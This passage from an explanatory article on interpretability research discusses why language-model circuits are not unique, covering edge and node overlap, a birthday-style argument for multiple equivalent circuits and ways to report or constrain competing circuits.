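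The degree of overlap also depends on whether researchers count edges, nodes or single neurons. Pairs of circuits with few edges in common shared many more of their nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that circuits for different tasks often shared most of their heads and MLP blocks, but had a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.12 when the components were single neurons.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that several circuits should exist. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is the sum of the amounts its edges add. There are so many possible sets of edges that two of them must have nearly the same sum, just as two people in a large enough crowd must share a birthday. If these two sets overlap little, they are different circuits with nearly the same effect.

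This argument has two weaknesses. First, the circuits must match on every prompt, and each additional prompt multiplies the number of possible results. For example, suppose there are 156 edges, one for each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, and each contributes between −1 and 1 to the logit difference. The argument then guarantees that two of the 78-edge circuits match to within 0.01 on every prompt only if there are ten prompts or fewer. Second, the argument proves only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is an assumption.

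### What to do about competing circuits

One way to narrow the set of possible circuits is to use stricter criteria. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning masks to give the correct name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06. When they trained the masks to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest similarity was 0.34. Some of the variation between circuits therefore comes from training only for correct answers. Méloux and colleagues also discuss combining several complementary criteria, though they found in small networks that more than one explanation can pass even strict tests.

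Another option is to report many circuits instead of one. In their later study, Méloux and colleagues propose a probability distribution over circuits, with the bootstrap circuits as a first approximation. Makou and colleagues keep the edges that appear in most repeated searches. But edge frequencies alone can hide alternatives. For $\max(a,b)$, a search in random order returns $a$ in half of its runs and $b$ in the other half, so requiring a clear majority would remove both, even though the output needs one of them. The report would also have to show which edges occur together and which replace each other.

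Researchers could also stop requiring a unique circuit and accept any circuit that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the model. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic standard, which suits controlling a model more than understanding it. The standard still rules out some circuits, depending on which interventions are tested. For $\max(a,b)$, the circuit $\{a\}$ correctly predicts that removing $b$ changes nothing, but wrongly predicts that removing $a$ destroys the output. The circuit $\{a,b\}$ predicts both results correctly.
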